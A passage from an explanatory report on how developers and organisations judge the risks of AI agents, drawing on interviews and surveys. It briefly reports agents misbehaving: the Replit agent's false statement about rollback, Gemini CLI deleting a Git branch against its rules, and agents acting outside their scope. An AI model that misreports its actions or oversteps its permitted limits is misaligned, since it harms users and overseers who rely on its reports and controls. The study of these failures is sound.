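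Safety work also competed for time and money. Twenty-two developers mentioned the engineering cost of controls, twelve said controls could make the agent less useful, and nine mentioned time pressure. Developers can easily see these drawbacks before launch, but it is harder to see the incidents that a control prevents.

### Little guidance, and tools that other teams built

Nine developers said they lacked established practice, expertise or guidance on agents. One said there were "zero resources available", and another couldn't find senior colleagues who had built agents. They relied on their own judgement and on experience with older kinds of AI. Eight also found it hard to separate what agents could really do from the hype.

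Developers in this position might well rely on a vendor's manual or a course, but this is an inference, because the interview questions didn't cover what developers had read or which courses they had taken.

Fourteen developers judged how ready they were for a risk by their confidence in the model, the tools and the architecture, and they tended to rank the risk lower when they trusted these. This is reasonable if the trust comes from a relevant test. One developer ranked a risk lower because the system already had a step that verified the agent's work. Some developers ranked a risk higher when nobody knew how to fix it. One put leaks of company data first because an agent can leak data in many unpredictable ways and the remedies aren't well understood.

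Fifteen developers said they had limited ownership of risks in components that other teams built, or of risks outside their role. One, who considered regulation the organisation's problem, said, "I'm the tech guy." Another had to work around a vulnerability in a tool because the team responsible for the tool didn't consider the vulnerability a priority. This is the problem of shared responsibility within a single company, and a shop that buys its agent from a vendor would have even less influence over the people who could fix the fault.

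### The developer who ranked invented tool calls last

One platform engineer, who worked on a customer-support agent, gave an unusually direct reason for ranking a risk low. The engineer's five risks, from most to least important, were:

1. incomplete evaluation of the agent
2. behaviour that is hard to reproduce
3. actions that nobody can explain or trace
4. too little information about how the agent works
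5. invented tool calls, in which the model calls the wrong tool or gives the right tool the wrong values

The fifth risk could make a support agent refund the wrong order. The engineer considered it a lesser concern because the team used ReAct, a method in which the model writes out its reasoning between tool calls, and because its agents "don't hallucinate anymore, especially with the larger models".

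Both reasons could make invented calls rarer, but neither shows how often they still happen. A model can reason correctly about a refund and then copy the wrong order number into the tool call. Larger models aren't guaranteed to be more reliable either, since Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller ones were often at least as consistent.

The team could get better evidence by comparing 500 of the agent's own tool calls with the correct ones, including awkward cases such as a customer with two orders for the same boots. If all 500 were right and errors were random, the true error rate would probably be below 0.6%. An agent that makes 1,000 refunds a month could still get six wrong, which may be tolerable with a €200 limit. To credit ReAct with the result, the team would also have to run the same cases without it.

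Lee and colleagues don't report whether the team had figures like these, and the engineer may have had months of logs. But the same engineer ranked incomplete evaluation first, and an incomplete evaluation is a weak basis for dismissing any particular error. The two rankings are consistent only if the team had tested tool calls much more thoroughly than everything else.

The five risks of 12 of the 35 developers included invented tool calls. Two developers ranked them first and two ranked them last. Their agents did different jobs, so they had no reason to agree, but some clearly still worried about invented tool calls despite newer models.

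### Controls that developers could not measure

Ten developers had trouble assessing risks, often because they had no set of correct answers to compare the agent's answers with. A developer of a legal agent said there was almost no way to call an answer correct or incorrect. Thirteen said agents were too new for mature controls to exist.

Seventeen of the developers worried that the controls were inconsistent. Many controls are language models, such as a second model that checks the first one's work. One developer called this "another point of failure". Suppose the refund agent gets 2% of refunds wrong, and the checking model missed one in ten wrong refunds in its own tests. If the two models fail independently, 0.2% of refunds will be wrong and get through. If they misread the same badly written complaints, the figure could be close to 2%. The shop can find the actual figure only by testing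 the two models together.

Many of the other controls limited the agent's autonomy. Fifteen developers fixed some of the agent's steps or answers in advance, eight limited its tools, and seven asked users to approve or revise its actions. One developer prevented an agent from using a confidential sales database together with Google Search, because the search might leak the data. This rule, like Salesforce's list of trusted web addresses, blocks one way for data to leak.

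Lee and colleagues see a tension here, since companies add risk by making products more agentic and developers then reduce it by making them less so. A refund agent loses little value when it is made less agentic, because a shop wants the same policy applied every time, but an agent for open-ended research would lose much more.

### Short runs and human checks in live systems

Teams outside IBM limit their agents in similar ways. *Measuring Agents in Production* examined 86 agents in live or pilot use in 2025. Of the 60 agents with data on steps, 68% took at most ten before a person stepped in, and 47% took fewer than five. For 74% of the 31 agents with data on evaluation, teams relied on people to check the agent's work. Sixteen of the twenty teams in the case studies defined the sequence of tasks in advance. One team's agent could only read data and write reports, which engineers then acted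 on.

This suggests that many deployers are more cautious than vendors' marketing, such as AWS's example of a finance agent that initiates payments. But the researchers found many of the teams through their own professional networks and at events for agent developers, so careful teams may have been more likely to take part. Amazon, Google, IBM and other companies funded the research, and two of its authors work at IBM Research. Agents have also improved since 2025, and teams may now let them run longer.

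The developers were cautious mainly about getting correct results. Teams in the interviews put quality ahead of security, which they expected the system's design to provide. Yet 69% of the agents in the survey retrieved confidential data. About half served a company's own employees, who are less likely than strangers to send a hostile message. A ten-step limit wouldn't protect the shop, because the refund agent can read a complaint and pay out in fewer than five steps.

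### Trust from reputation, isolation and habit

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, provide more direct evidence about what makes people trust an agent. They interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others about coding assistants. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 57% said they were more likely to grant a permission if they trusted the tool or vendor because of experience or reputation. The survey combined experience and reputation in one answer, so it can't show how much a vendor's reputation matters by itself.

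Isolation had a stronger effect, with 82% saying they were more likely to grant a permission in a controlled or isolated environment. This fits Unit 42's suspicion that the word "sandbox" led AWS customers to give their code interpreters powerful roles. But these answers are self-reported, and the survey didn't test whether the developers had checked what their environment isolated.

Practitioners may also overestimate how well they understand their agents. In the survey, 73% believed they fully understood what their agent did, but when interviewees had to explain this in their own words, almost half described partial understanding or none. A third of respondents had become less careful about permission requests over time. However, 63% had doubts about whether agents did what they claimed, unlike the Replit user, who believed the agent's false statement about rollback.

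*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) found that users were significantly less willing to grant permissions after their own agent made a mistake. Knowing about other people's incidents may not have the same effect. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the 147 who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice, 70% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of the 46 who knew of none.

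The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This doesn't show that news of incidents makes people careless, because the survey measured both at the same time. Developers who know the risks may also watch the agent as it works instead of reading each request. Still, the difference is a reason to doubt that publicizing incidents will be enough to make deployers careful.

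Developers who were careful in one part of the work weren't reliably careful in another either. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference small enough to be chance. Only 20% of respondents logged or audited what their agents did. An agent's freedom also depended far more on the developer than on the type of work, so a company that lets each developer set permissions may get very uneven protection.

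In *Losing and Reclaiming Control*, Yan (2026) used public bug reports to reconstruct 30 cases in which a coding agent (Claude Code, OpenAI Codex or Google's Gemini CLI) had surprised people. They had based their expectations on documented behaviour, settings, written instructions or what the agent had done before. They tended to treat all of these as one boundary, even though some were much weaker than others.

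In three cases, the user understood the control correctly, but it failed. One user had written rules against deleting Git branches, and Gemini CLI listed all fourteen rules as active, but the agent deleted a branch twice. In seventeen cases, the control worked as built, but the user couldn't see what it covered. For example, one person's safety rules loaded only when Claude Code opened a file with a particular tool, so they never applied when it edited files through shell commands. Bedrock's guardrail has the same kind of gap in its coverage of tools.

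These cases show that a user can set up a real control, check that it is on, and still be wrong about what it protects. The numbers don't measure how common these failures are, because Yan chose cases with detailed records and people rarely file a bug report when a control works.

### Confidence beside incidents and controls

The largest survey of organisations is by ISACA, a professional association for auditors and security staff that also sells training and certificates. Of the more than 3,400 professionals it polled, 56% didn't know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident (ISACA, 2026). Only 12% said their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems and tested it regularly. The poll covered AI systems in general, but an agent that can make payments needs a shutdown process more than most.

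Cequence Security, a security vendor, and the research firm Enterprise Management Associates asked about confidence more directly. SecurityBrief UK reports that they surveyed 202 IT and security leaders at organisations with at least 1,000 employees. While 94% were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, only 33% enforced least privilege. An agent had acted outside its intended scope at 65% of the organisations. If everyone answered all three questions, at least 61% were confident without enforcing least privilege (94 − 33), and at least 59% were confident despite such an incident (94 + 65 − 100).

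A Cloud Security Alliance (2026) survey of 418 IT and security professionals found a similar contrast. Token Security, which sells security products for agents, commissioned the survey, as The Paypers reports. According to a summary in Claw Times, 82% of organisations had found agents they hadn't known about, yet 68% of respondents had high confidence in their visibility into their agents. Some may have been confident because they had just found the unknown agents. The survey also found that 66% reported clear guardrails defining their agents' boundaries, while 65% reported at least one incident involving an agent in the past year.

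Incident rates like these depend heavily on the sample and the wording. Five days earlier, the Cloud Security Alliance had published another survey, commissioned by Zenity, in which the rate for security incidents in the past year was 47%.

Not every survey finds overconfidence. In Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026), fewer than half of the 306 security executives surveyed were confident that they could identify all their agents (47%) or centrally control what those agents could access (46%). Okta sells software for managing identities and access, so it benefits when executives feel they lack control, just as Cequence benefits when their confidence looks misplaced. The surveys also asked different people different questions. They are better evidence that many organisations lack basic controls than that deployers as a group are overconfident.

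### The missing experiment on documentation and training

No study seems to have measured how a vendor's documentation, marketing or training changes a deployer's belief that an agent is safe. ISACA found that 33% of organisations now train all their employees in AI, up from 22% a year earlier, but that figure doesn't measure what the employees came to believe.

In the closest experiment, reported in *The Transparency Trap* (2026), people rated passages of AI advice that carried different disclaimers. Across 378 ratings, average trust was 3.94 out of 5, and participants generally found the advice credible whichever disclaimer they saw. Deployers choosing an agent platform have more time and more at stake than these readers, so the result may not apply to them. One of the IBM developers had used a disclaimer as a risk control but described it as "just giving up."

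In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who consulted documentation when reviewing an agent's code more often let the agent read secrets without close review. This was one of 76 combinations the researchers could test, and they don't interpret it as causal. The documentation may not have been about agent safety.

Research on secure programming suggests that a study should measure what people do as well as what they believe. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), developers knew that researchers would evaluate the security of their code. Nobody wrote fully secure code, with or without AI help, but most participants were confident that they had. In *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), the fourteen developers expressed concern about the security of AI-written code, but none mentioned security in their first prompts to the coding assistant.

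An experiment on documentation would be fairly cheap. Researchers could give one group of developers the original description of AWS's sandbox, in which AWS promised complete isolation, and give another group the current one. Both groups would then set up the same refund agent and choose which data its code interpreter could read. If 60% of the first group and 40% of the second let the interpreter read the whole order database, about a hundred people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A third group could take a short course on prompt injection before reading the original description, which would show whether training protects people from a misleading page.
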